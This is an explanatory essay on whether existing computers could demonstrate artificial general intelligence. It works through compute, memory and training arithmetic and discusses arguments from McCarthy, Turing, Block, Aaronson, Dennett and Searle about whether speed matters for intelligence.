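# Is current hardware fast enough to demonstrate artificial general intelligence?

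## What "fast enough" means for a computer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can, though researchers differ on the exact definition. Two claims recur in forecasts of when AGI will arrive. One is that existing computers could demonstrate AGI with the right program, even if that program ran too slowly to be useful. The other is that nobody can say how much computing power AGI needs, because nobody has specified exactly what it must do.

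John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought computers had long been fast enough to be intelligent. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for lay readers, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He acknowledged that some people thought much faster computers were necessary as well as new ideas. He also asked whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not relate it to human intelligence, and answered "Not yet". He explained that researchers understood only some of the mechanisms of intelligence, so they could not say in general which computational procedures to call intelligent.

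The two answers are hard to reconcile, because the usual way to show that a 1977 machine is fast enough for a job is to count the steps in the job, and nobody can count the steps in something undefined. McCarthy gave no count. His confidence seems to come from his view of why AI programs use so much computing power. He wrote that when computers need a lot of computation to do as well as people, this shows that the programmers don't understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. His main example was chess. Programs played at grandmaster level by brute force, and beating a world champion that way meant looking at 200 million positions per second. He expected that a better understanding of how people play would lead to programs that matched human strength with far less computation.

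That may well be right about chess, but McCarthy's claim about 1977 assumes that an efficient method exists for everything people do, and that it needs little enough computation for a machine of that date. A grandmaster does not consciously look at 200 million positions a second, but the brain may do a great deal of calculation unconsciously. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. That is an estimate of a sufficient amount. The minimum could be much lower, and would have to be lower for McCarthy's claim to hold.

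### Counting operations

The usual unit of calculation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. A petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Manufacturers quote a peak speed, the rate a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units worked all the time. Real programs fall short of it, and utilisation is the share of the peak that a program gets. The running time is then:

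**time = operations / (peak speed × utilisation)**

ResNet-152 is a program that recognises what is in a picture. Like most modern AI systems, it was made by training, a long calculation that adjusts the program's internal numbers until it performs well. Carlsmith cites about 10¹⁹ FLOP for training it and about 10¹⁰ FLOP for running it, which means using the finished program to classify one new image. Training therefore takes about a billion times as much computation as classifying one image. The Rubin GPU, a current AI chip from NVIDIA, has a peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. If training reaches 40 percent of that peak, it takes 10¹⁹ / (4 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 6,250 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters, on one chip.

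The 40 percent is an assumption, and utilisation varies widely between tasks. LineShine, a Chinese machine, leads the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it reached about 80 percent of its theoretical peak on High Performance Linpack, the test used for the ranking, which solves a huge set of equations in a form that suits the hardware. On HPCG, a test in which the machine spends far more time waiting for data, TOP500 records 22 petaflop/s, under 1 percent of the same peak. The same machine can therefore take a hundred times longer on one job than on another with the same number of operations.

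The numerator of the formula, the number of operations, presents a bigger difficulty. It depends on the program, and two programs that do the same task can use enormously different numbers of operations. ResNet-152 is a specific program, so its operations can be counted, but there is no agreed program for AGI.

### Memory and the movement of data

A computer also needs enough memory and a fast enough way to move data, as well as speed in FLOP/s. Carlsmith points out that if a machine cannot store the information it needs, or get it to the right place in time, its arithmetic units sit idle or are useless. He cites Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation without the roughly 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all its connections. Izhikevich's program instead regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Extra calculation can sometimes make up for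 missing memory, but it takes more time.

The same limit applies to today's AI models, which consist mostly of a very long list of numbers. A model of one trillion numbers at one byte each fills 1,000 gigabytes (GB). In the slides *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy (2026) lists 192 GB of memory for Google's TPU v7, an AI chip. Five of these chips hold only 960 GB, so the model needs six just to store its numbers. It needs four Rubin GPUs, which have 288 GB each. Either set of chips must also have room for the data the model is working on.

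Speed also depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move between its memory and its processors per second. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the trillion-number model uses every one of its numbers for each token, six TPU v7 chips, each reading 7.37 terabytes per second, need about 23 milliseconds to read the whole model, so one user gets at most 44 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes far less time. At one multiplication and one addition per number, a token requires 2 × 10¹² operations, which six chips with a combined peak of 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s could finish in 0.15 milliseconds. The arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users together, so that the chips use each number for all of them every time they read it from memory. The chips then produce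 many more tokens in total, but each user still gets at most 44 per second.

Memory has also improved more slowly than peak speed. By Hennessy's figures, peak speed rose 50-fold between the TPU v2 and the TPU v7, while memory size and bandwidth each rose about 12-fold. He also reports that a 16-bit multiplication uses 1.1 picojoules, while one access to memory outside the chip uses 1,300 to 2,600. A forecast that extrapolates only FLOP/s will tend to overestimate what the hardware can do.

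### What current machines can do

The figures for a single chip come from NVIDIA's specifications, and those for a supercomputer come from the November 2026 TOP500 list, on which LineShine ranked first. Owners of AI data centers do not publish full specifications, so Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the centers' size from satellite images, permits and company statements.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, in Indiana, first on 6 November at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee, at 946. Newer figures from Epoch AI rank Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts and the equivalent of about 1.475 million H100s, an older NVIDIA chip commonly used as a yardstick. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), an August entry, equates 1.112 million H100s with 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second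 on 8-bit numbers. At the same rate, the site now has a peak of about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations per second.

| Machine | Operations per second | Size of the numbers | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU (one chip) | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 8-bit | Manufacturer's peak | NVIDIA |
| LineShine (supercomputer) | 2.198 × 10¹⁸ | 64-bit | Measured on Linpack | TOP500 |
| Colossus 2 (AI data center) | about 2.9 × 10²¹ | 8-bit | Peak, from outside estimates | Epoch AI |

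These rows are not directly comparable. Scientific simulation usually needs 64-bit numbers, while AI models can use much less precise ones, which the hardware processes far faster. The Rubin GPU reaches 17.5 petaflop/s on 8-bit numbers, 4 on 16-bit numbers and only 0.033 on 64-bit numbers. NVIDIA's highest figure for the same chip, 50 petaflop/s, is for 4-bit numbers and is what the company calls a sparse specification, meaning it assumes the chip can skip some of the work because many of the numbers are zero. The chip's listed speed therefore varies by a factor of about 1,500, depending on which specification is used.

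The data center is still much faster than the supercomputer. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), LineShine runs only 3.6 times faster when it moves from 64-bit numbers to a mixture of sizes. That would bring it to about 8 exaflop/s, compared with a peak of some 2,900 for Colossus 2. The same article attributes the record low number of new machines on the November list to the flow of hardware into AI data centers.

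Power is also a poor guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates that site's capacity as equivalent to 818,000 H100s, well below that of Colossus 2 in August, even though Colossus 2 used less electricity. All the estimates are rough. Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80 percent of the time, and cautions that a whole data center is not necessarily used for a single training run.

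What counts as "current hardware" also changes quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A claim that existing computers are too slow therefore needs a date. McCarthy's claim depends less on its date, since anything that was fast enough in 1977 is still fast enough now.

### Four questions in one phrase

The question "Are computers fast enough for AGI?" can mean any of four things, and the answer can be yes for one meaning and no for another.

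**Can the machine run one copy at any speed?** This requires enough storage, but FLOP/s hardly matters because a slow machine only takes longer. The trillion-number model would fit on an ordinary disk, and a computer that read it from there at 5 gigabytes per second would need at least 200 seconds for each token. If it kept running long enough, it would produce the same text as the six chips. This is the weakest requirement, and the claim that existing machines could give a slow demonstration relies on it.

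**Can it run one copy at human speed?** A convenient measure is the slowdown factor, the number of seconds a machine needs to do what the system is meant to do in one second. If conversation takes about four tokens per second, the computer with the disk has a slowdown factor of 800, while the six chips are about ten times faster than they need to be. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s applies to this question. A single Rubin GPU exceeds that figure on paper, but this doesn't show that the chip can match a brain, because the estimate assumes adequate memory and bandwidth. Carlsmith warned against using it to draw conclusions about particular computers.

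**Can it train the system?** Training can take far more computation than running the trained system (a billion times more for ResNet-152). DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, played 4.9 million games against itself during training. Today, Colossus 2 could perform about 10²⁸ 8-bit operations in 100 days, assuming 40 percent utilisation and no other work. Whether that is enough for AGI depends on the training method and on what the trained system must be able to do.

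McCarthy's "if only we knew how to program them" leaves out the computing power needed for training, since a programmer who knows what to write doesn't need to train anything. But Carlsmith describes training as a way of turning computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. On that view, computing power can make up for some of the missing knowledge. A modest computer might then be enough to run an AGI even if only an enormous one could find the program. When people disagree about whether hardware is holding AGI back, sometimes one side means the hardware to run an AGI and the other means the hardware to train one.

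**Can it run the system at an affordable price?** A laboratory might pay a thousand dollars an hour for a demonstration, but an employer choosing between the system and a worker would compare its cost with a wage. The answer depends on the price of electricity and chips and on how many users can share the chips, none of which FLOP/s measures. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin system cuts the cost per million tokens to a tenth of the previous generation's. That is the seller's own figure, based on one model and "subject to change". Even so, an AI system that is too expensive to use on one generation of chips may be affordable on the next, even if its abilities haven't changed.

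## The argument that existing machines could give a slow demonstration

People who think existing computers could demonstrate AGI, however slowly, usually argue from three premises:

1. A general-purpose computer with enough memory can run any program that another computer can run, only more slowly.
2. An ability is shown by what a system does, however long the system takes to do it.
3. Once something works, efficiency follows.

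The argument's conclusion is that existing hardware could demonstrate AGI if somebody knew the program. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to establish this. Premise 3 explains why it matters, since a machine that takes days over a short conversation is no use until someone speeds it up. This section examines premise 1 and leaves aside the separate disputes over whether speed is part of intelligence and whether efficiency does follow.

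### How one computer imitates another

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. Each such machine does one job, but Turing showed that one of them, a universal machine, could read any other machine's rules off the tape and carry them out. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with a finite tape. Its program is the table of rules, stored in memory alongside the data. According to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, groups in Britain and the United States had set out to build an electronic universal machine by the end of 1945.

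*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think, gives a simple example. A wheel with three positions clicks round once a second unless someone holds it with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. A small table gives the wheel's next position for each combination of present position and lever. A digital computer that stores this table can work out everything the wheel will do. The same method works on any machine that jumps between a finite number of definite states, including another digital computer. The full table for a computer would be too large to write out, since the one then running at Manchester had about 2¹⁶⁵,⁰⁰⁰ possible states. The imitating computer instead stores the contents of the other machine's memory and the rules for its instructions, and works out each new state as needed.

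Turing concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design different machines for different computing jobs. He applied this even to Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century machine of wheels and cards that Babbage never finished. Turing thought it would have run about 100 times slower than the Manchester machine, but he considered the two equivalent in principle.

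Turing said that the imitating computer needs adequate storage and a new program for each machine it imitates, and that it must work fast enough if a person is going to question it. He was asking whether any "imaginable computers" could hold a conversation like a person's, so he allowed himself to assume as much storage and speed as that required. A slow demonstration would not have to meet the speed condition, but it would still need adequate storage, and existing machines would have to provide it.

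One computer can usually imitate another with only a modest slowdown. It replaces each instruction of the original with a short sequence of its own. A processor that can add only 8-bit numbers adds two 64-bit numbers in eight steps, carrying from each step to the next, so its additions take about eight times as long, regardless of how long the program runs. Multiplication slows down more, but still by a fixed factor. One processor can also imitate a machine with a thousand processors by doing the work of each in turn, which takes about a thousand times as long. This is why McCarthy could write that parallelism "itself presents no advantages" beyond speed.

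Turing's original tape machine is slower, because it has to move along the tape to reach its data. Even with several tapes, it may need the square of the number of steps that an ordinary computer takes, so a billion steps could become 10¹⁸. "Only more slowly" can therefore mean taking a billion times as many steps.

There may also be machines that do far better than a constant factor. Daniel Dewey's *Additively efficient universal computers* gives evidence that some physically possible computers could simulate any other with only a fixed overhead, however long the program runs. Existing computers may not be among them. If large quantum computers are possible, Dewey's machines would have to simulate those with a fixed overhead too, and nobody knows how to make an ordinary computer do that.

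### The arithmetic of a slow answer

A system's slowdown factor follows from two numbers:

**slowdown factor = operations needed per second of thought / operations the machine sustains per second**

Suppose, for illustration, that an AGI program needs 10¹⁸ FLOP for each second of thought. A machine that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 1,000 seconds to compute one second of thought, and one that sustains 10¹² FLOP/s would take a million seconds.

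| Task | At human speed | Slowdown of 1,000 | Slowdown of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering one question | 1 minute | 16.7 hours | 1.9 years |
| A short conversation | 5 minutes | 3.5 days | 9.5 years |
| A week's work | 40 hours | 4.6 years | 4,600 years |
| Learning from birth to adulthood | 20 years | 20,000 years | 20 million years |

The five-minute row matches the test that Turing had in mind. In his imitation game, an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by asking typed questions. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would make the right identification no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes. At a slowdown of 1,000, a laboratory could run that test in half a week. The interrogator would notice the delay, so someone would have to delay the human's answers as well.

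A laboratory could tolerate the first two rows of the middle column, and perhaps the third, but not the last. A slow machine can show what the known program does if that program is a finished mind, with its learning already in place. The same machine is far too slow if the program is an infant's mind that has to develop first, which McCarthy calls a "child machine". Developers would also have to supply the learner with recordings or a simulated world that runs just as slowly, because people won't wait a thousand times longer than usual for a response and the physical world doesn't slow down to match.

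The length of a demonstration also depends greatly on which existing machine is used, since their speeds on this program differ by a factor of more than a million. Twenty years of thought at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second takes about 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Colossus 2, at 40 percent of its estimated 8-bit peak, could do that many in about six days. This assumes that 8-bit numbers are precise enough and that all the chips could share the work evenly, which may be impossible because what a learner does next depends on what it has just learned.

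### What patience cannot replace

This arithmetic applies only if the program fits in the machine's memory. Extra calculation can make up for missing memory only when the machine can recompute the missing information. Izhikevich's brain simulation could regenerate its connections at every time step because a program had generated them originally. A system usually can't regenerate what it has learned from experience without repeating the experience.

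Storage also sets a hard limit. A machine with *n* bits of storage has 2ⁿ possible states. If two different histories leave it in the same state, it will behave identically from then on, so it has lost whatever distinguished them. The Manchester machine's 165,000 bits could hold about 20,000 characters of text, and the program would use some of that space. However long it ran, it could not remember a novel and discuss the plot unless someone attached more storage.

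The obvious reply is to attach more storage. Turing pointed out that there is no theoretical difficulty in adding more as a calculation requires it, and disks are cheap. He guessed that a computer would need about 10⁹ bits of storage, or 125 megabytes, to do well in the imitation game. That is about 6,000 times what the Manchester machine had, and far less than a phone holds now. The trillion-number model from the earlier example needs 8 × 10¹² bits, about 48 million times the Manchester machine's storage, and still fits on an ordinary disk.

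The memory objection is therefore much more serious for old computers than for current ones. The claim that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for AGI depends on there being a program small enough to fit in their storage, and nobody knows whether one exists. For today's machines, the objection applies only if an AGI would need vastly more storage than anyone has built, as at least one program would.

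### Programs that exist only on paper

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an hour of sensible conversation without thinking. Its programmers first list every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour. They keep only those that read as a conversation in which one party always answers sensibly, perhaps as they imagine Block's Aunt Bertha would. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with everything said so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Block thought that such a machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

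The table is finite, so a computer could hold it in principle, but it would need far more entries than there are atoms in the visible universe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, puts the number of atoms at about 10⁸⁰. Even a much shorter conversation of 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and a space, could be any of 27¹⁰⁰⁰ texts, or about 10¹⁴³¹. Most of these are gibberish, but excluding them doesn't help enough. Block's own rough estimate for an hour-long test allowed 100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each, and came to 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

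Block replied to this objection that his machine only had to be logically possible. That is fair, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But logical possibility doesn't support a claim about existing machines. Block also suggested ways to shrink the table, such as storing shared openings only once or restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, but he admitted that these only postpone the explosion in the table's size.

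Aaronson uses the same table to argue that passing a conversational test of consciousness is a computable task. Suppose that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one of them is satisfied that the other is conscious. A table of every possible exchange up to that length is absurdly large but finite, and a computer can in principle follow any finite table. So anyone who thinks that no computer could ever pass such a test must argue that it would take too much time, memory or program text.

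This gives the argument for a slow demonstration only limited support. Aaronson shows that some program for the task exists, but the only one he exhibits would not fit in the universe. He also states the conjecture that every program able to pass would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If that were true, each added symbol would multiply the resources needed, no program could do much better than the giant table, and the argument would fail. He finds no compelling evidence for the conjecture, but says that even if it were true, mathematicians would have little hope of proving it at present, since they can't yet prove much simpler conjectures about the minimum resources a computation needs.

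A program can need an impractical amount of time, just as it can need an impractical amount of memory. Aaronson recounts a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956 about searching for mathematical proofs. A computer can always settle whether a statement has a proof of 1,000 symbols or fewer by trying every candidate. With two possible symbols, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, candidates. A machine that checked 10²¹ of them every second would need about 10²⁸⁰ seconds, whereas the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The program would be short and need hardly any memory, so any computer could run it, "only more slowly", but it would not finish in any practical amount of time.

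Premise 1 is therefore true of ordinary digital computers, but the argument also requires an AGI program that fits in existing storage and runs with a slowdown factor in the thousands or perhaps millions, rather than 10²⁸⁰. The best reason to think such a program exists is the human brain. It has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, and it holds conversations in real time without using a lookup table larger than the universe. If a computer can simulate the relevant brain processes within those storage and speed limits, then such a program exists, whether or not anyone finds a simpler one.

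### If the brain relied on quantum computation

A brain is not a digital computer, so premise 1 doesn't cover it directly. Turing conceded that everything in nature moves continuously and that machines with separate states are a convenient fiction. Block argued that the difference is harmless here, because rounding off the signals that reach a person's senses would not change behavior if the steps were fine enough. He also imagined a computer that mimics a person by calculating the path of every particle in the body under Newton's laws. The calculation would be gigantic, but the computer would solve the same equations over and over, so the amount of computation would grow only in proportion to the length of the conversation, with an hour taking about sixty times as much as a minute.

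Real particles obey quantum mechanics, however, and the computation needed to simulate them can grow exponentially with their number. Suppose that measuring each particle has two possible results. Describing *n* such particles in an entangled state, in which they can't be described separately, takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 100 particles that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that handled 10²¹ of these numbers per second would take 40 years to go through the list once. For 200 particles it would take about 5 × 10³¹ years. Some methods use far less memory, but the time they take can still grow exponentially. If thinking depended on large entangled states in the brain, simulating it on existing computers might be possible in principle but take far too long to be practical.

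*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), by Richard Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, gives three replies to the objection that the brain may use quantum computing. First, they say there is no evidence of quantum coherence, the orderly behavior that a quantum computer depends on, at the levels of the brain that matter for intelligent behavior. It seemed unlikely because physicists had not observed it in any similarly large and wet system. Second, even if the brain did use quantum computing, human-level intelligence might not need it, because there are often many ways to solve the same problem. Third, if intelligence did need it, engineers would have to develop quantum computers first, which would cause only a small delay. Loosemore and Goertzel call this last reply the "killer counterargument".

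This reply may be a good answer to the question they were addressing, which was whether AI would one day improve itself very quickly. But it doesn't support a slow demonstration on *existing* machines, because it implies that those machines might be the wrong kind. Only the other two replies help here, and the lack of evidence is the stronger of them. It is plausible that another route to intelligence exists, but if the brain is hard to simulate, the brain is no longer evidence that a manageable program exists, and we would need other grounds for thinking so.

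People's difficulty with factoring large numbers is also weak, indirect evidence that brains lack the powers of a large quantum computer. Such a computer could factor large numbers much faster than any known method for ordinary computers, so if brains had the same powers, one might expect some sign of them in tasks like this. Aaronson notes that people find factoring hard and that computers are better at it. The evidence is weak because evolution had no reason to make anyone good at factoring. Aaronson also allows that other human abilities, such as painting or writing poetry, could be hard to simulate.

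The claim that ordinary computers need exponential time to simulate quantum ones is also unproven, though Aaronson calls it a profound and plausible conjecture. The objection therefore holds only if the brain relies on quantum computation and ordinary computers can't simulate that computation quickly. Both claims are unproven, and the first looks considerably less likely.

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff go further, suggesting that human intelligence depends on quantum gravity in a way that even quantum computers could not reproduce. Loosemore and Goertzel dismiss this as "blue-sky speculation". If the strongest version were right and some part of human thought were not computable, no digital computer could carry out the same process at any speed. A computer could still produce the same conversations in principle, because every human conversation is finite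 and could be stored in Aaronson's table.

### What the absence of a slow AGI showed

People sometimes argue that because existing computers could run an AGI slowly, anyone who had the program could have demonstrated one. For decades nobody demonstrated one at any speed, so they conclude that the software was missing and that faster computers would not have helped.

The inference is sound up to its last step. If the hardware could have run the program and nobody ran it, then nobody had it. But faster computers might have been what people needed in order to find it. For ResNet-152, the image classifier that Carlsmith cites, training took a billion times as much computation as one run. Suppose that the same ratio held between an AGI's training and one second of its thought, and return to the program that needs 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Training it would take 10²⁷ FLOP. The machine that sustains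 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would then take:

- 16.7 hours to give a one-minute answer
- about 32,000 years to complete the training

Anyone given the trained program could demonstrate it on that machine within a day, but nobody could have trained it there. Under the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could train it in about ten days. Nobody knows the real ratio for AGI, and an image classifier is a poor guide to it, but even a ratio a thousand times smaller would mean 32 years of training on the slower machine.

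AlphaGo Zero illustrates the same point. A computer that took a whole day to play one game with the finished system could still demonstrate its strength. At that rate, however, playing the 4.9 million games of its training would take more than 13,000 years, and playing the 29 million used to train a larger version, which Carlsmith mentions, would take almost 80,000. The lack of a slow Go champion would therefore not have proved that only an idea was missing. An idea was missing, but someone who had it would also have needed a much faster computer to train the system.

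Nothing rules out McCarthy's idea that a programmer who understood intelligence well enough could skip the training. Better methods also reduce the computing power that training needs, and Carlsmith refers to work showing that this has happened over time for vision models. On this view, a shortage of computing power for training is really a shortage of good ideas about training. But then we can't infer from the absence of a slow AGI whether computing power or ideas were scarcer, because more of either might have produced one sooner.

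Even if an efficient program exists, it may be too hard to find. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the suggestion that a program might simulate a brain efficiently while the search for that program takes exponential resources. Evolution did find the human brain, which gives some reason for optimism, but it took about four billion years and the resources of a planet. Aaronson says that complexity theory is nowhere near being able to calculate whether that was a long or a short time for such a search.

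Slow hardware also makes it harder to write a program by hand, because programmers find their mistakes by running the program and watching what happens. At a slowdown of 1,000, a programmer who needs to see ten minutes of a system's behavior waits a week for each test and gets about fifty tests a year. On a machine a thousand times faster, the same programmer could run fifty tests in just over eight hours. The finished program might work on the slower machine, but the programmer would be much more likely to finish it on the faster one.

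## Whether speed is part of intelligence

Premise 2 of the argument for a slow demonstration holds that what a system does shows its ability, however long it takes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) gave a reason to doubt this in *Fast Thinking*, a chapter of *The Intentional Stance*. He argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, and that a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to look after itself is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complex it is.

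Dennett meant speed relative to the surroundings. In a universe where everything that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing, but the slowed creature would be helpless in our universe. On this view, an intelligent system only has to keep up with the events it must deal with, and no particular number of operations per second makes it intelligent.

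Dennett then compared two machines running the same program, one of them about a million times slower than the other. In one sense they have the same capabilities, since they compute the same answers from the same inputs, but only the fast one could guide a body through the real world. He thought we might reasonably call the fast machine a mind but not the slow one. He also imagined someone defending the Reagan administration's planned missile shield by arguing that the right software could definitely be written, even though it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything.

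The missile example is convincing because an interceptor that arrives late is useless, but it is less convincing about intelligence in general. Dennett himself mentions that some people had suggested that certain patients with Parkinson's disease might have brains that are terribly slow but otherwise normal. He asks whether such patients are demented and leaves the question open, noting that the condition is crippling either way. But a doctor could find out by giving them more time. If a patient eventually answered every question correctly, most people would say that the patient's reasoning was slow but intact. Dennett's argument shows that slowness can be crippling, but not that a slow thinker lacks intelligence.

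The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that the philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed with Dennett, concluding in 1989 that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. It adds that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would be no evidence about whether we understand our own languages. Dennett could accept that, since people keep up well enough with human surroundings. But he would have to say that people who moved to the aliens' world would stop being practically intelligent, although nothing in their heads had changed. The disagreement is largely about whether "intelligent" describes a system or how well the system copes with a particular environment.

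### Speed and quality of thought

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Speed superintelligence*, by Pablo, a speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. According to the forum's entry *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. A machine that had deeper insights than any person but took a year over each would not qualify as either. Even the definition of quality superintelligence includes a minimum speed, though perhaps only because Bostrom is interested in systems that could have large effects on the world.

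*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) examines what happens when an agent, meaning anything that observes its environment and acts on it, speeds up or slows down. If the agent and its environment slow down by the same factor, they interact exactly as before, and without an outside clock there is no net effect. If only the agent slows down, it receives more information per action but has less time to think about what it observes, so its decisions are better informed but less well reasoned. If only the agent speeds up, it can think for longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, though there may be a limit to how much an agent can do with a fixed amount of information.

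Hutter concluded that faster hardware does not necessarily mean more intelligence. He pointed out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster. A dog would presumably still not learn algebra if it had a hundred times longer to think.

However, he did not find a clear boundary between the two. Many AI programs are anytime algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. For example, a chess program can look further ahead if it has more time for each move. A commenter on the forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* recalls, without giving a source, that in 1997 chess programs on consumer machines could match the top human players, but only with orders of magnitude more thinking time. In a tournament with clocks, a slow computer has to cut its search short and plays worse. Without a clock, it plays the same moves as a fast computer running the same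 search, but takes longer.

### Two rooms

A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out the steps of any of these programs by hand. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used this fact to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand it either. Some objected that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man inside doesn't. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and would still not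 understand Chinese.

Suppose the rules Searle follows by hand were those of the trillion-number language model described earlier, which needs 2 × 10¹² operations per token. At one operation per second, without sleeping, he would take about 63,000 years to produce each token.

In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), Paul and Patricia Churchland report Searle's view that speed is strictly irrelevant, because a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. His Chinese room argument therefore doesn't support Dennett's, and it would apply equally to a computer that answered instantly. It also doesn't count against a slow demonstration of AGI if AGI is defined by what a machine can do, since Searle grants that the room's answers are perfect. The argument matters only to someone who also requires AGI to understand what it is doing, and that person wouldn't accept good answers as proof at any speed.

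The Churchlands replied to Searle's Chinese room argument with a thought experiment set shortly after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man in a dark room pumps a magnet up and down. By Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so a critic concludes that light must be something else. The critic has overlooked that a hand moves the magnet too slowly to produce visible light, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. At one cycle per second, each wave would be 300,000 kilometers long, whereas the waves we see are less than a thousandth of a millimeter long.

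The Churchlands agreed with Searle that his room doesn't understand Chinese. But they denied that this shows symbol manipulation can never amount to understanding, because the same reasoning applied to the dark room would show that electromagnetic waves can never amount to light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Steven Pinker put more weight on the room's slowness. He thought Searle had slowed the computation so much that people no longer think of it as understanding, and that they then wrongly conclude the fast version isn't understanding either.

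Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, rejected the comparison with light. He wrote that electromagnetic waves have physical effects that explain light, but a program's symbols can only bring about the program's next step. The computer's hardware does have physical powers, but the view he was attacking holds that only the program matters. If he is right, no increase in speed would help the Chinese room, and his objection applies equally to slow and fast computers.

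The luminous room is a fair warning against judging a slow process by how it looks. Someone who watched Searle shuffle papers for a year would see nothing resembling a conversation. But an observer can save the symbols that come out of Searle's room and read them later at normal speed, and they will be the same symbols that a fast machine would have produced. Nobody can do this with the waves from the magnet, which are too long to affect the eye however long one waits. As with Dennett's slow twin, their rate determines what they can do. Whether slowness matters depends on whether the result is still useful when it arrives late.

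### Theorems, conversations and moving cars

Proving a theorem has no deadline, and mathematicians can check the finished proof at their own pace. A machine that takes ten years to find a proof therefore demonstrates the ability to prove theorems as fully as one that takes ten seconds.

Even here, "however long it takes" needs a limit. If time didn't matter, the exhaustive search in Gödel's letter would be better at mathematics than any person, but it takes far more steps than any computer could carry out. A slow demonstration takes the same steps as a fast one, but each step takes longer. Premise 2 is plausible only if it means that the time per step doesn't matter but the number of steps does.

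A conversation has a soft deadline, meaning that it loses value gradually as delays grow. Slowed by a factor of 1,000, it moves at about the pace of an exchange of letters, and people can show intelligence in letters. But the human partner doesn't slow down with the machine. While waiting for a reply, an interrogator can lose track of the conversation, look something up or think of a trickier question, so a slow conversation is not quite the same test as a fast one. Delays matter more in speech than in typing, because speakers interrupt one another and read meaning into pauses. A slow machine could show that it can find the right words, but not that it can keep up in a spoken argument.

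Catching a ball and driving have hard deadlines, after which a correct response is useless. If a driver takes 0.3 seconds to react to a hazard, a car moving at 30 meters per second travels nine meters in that time. If the driver were 1,000 times slower, the reaction would take five minutes and the car would travel nine kilometers.

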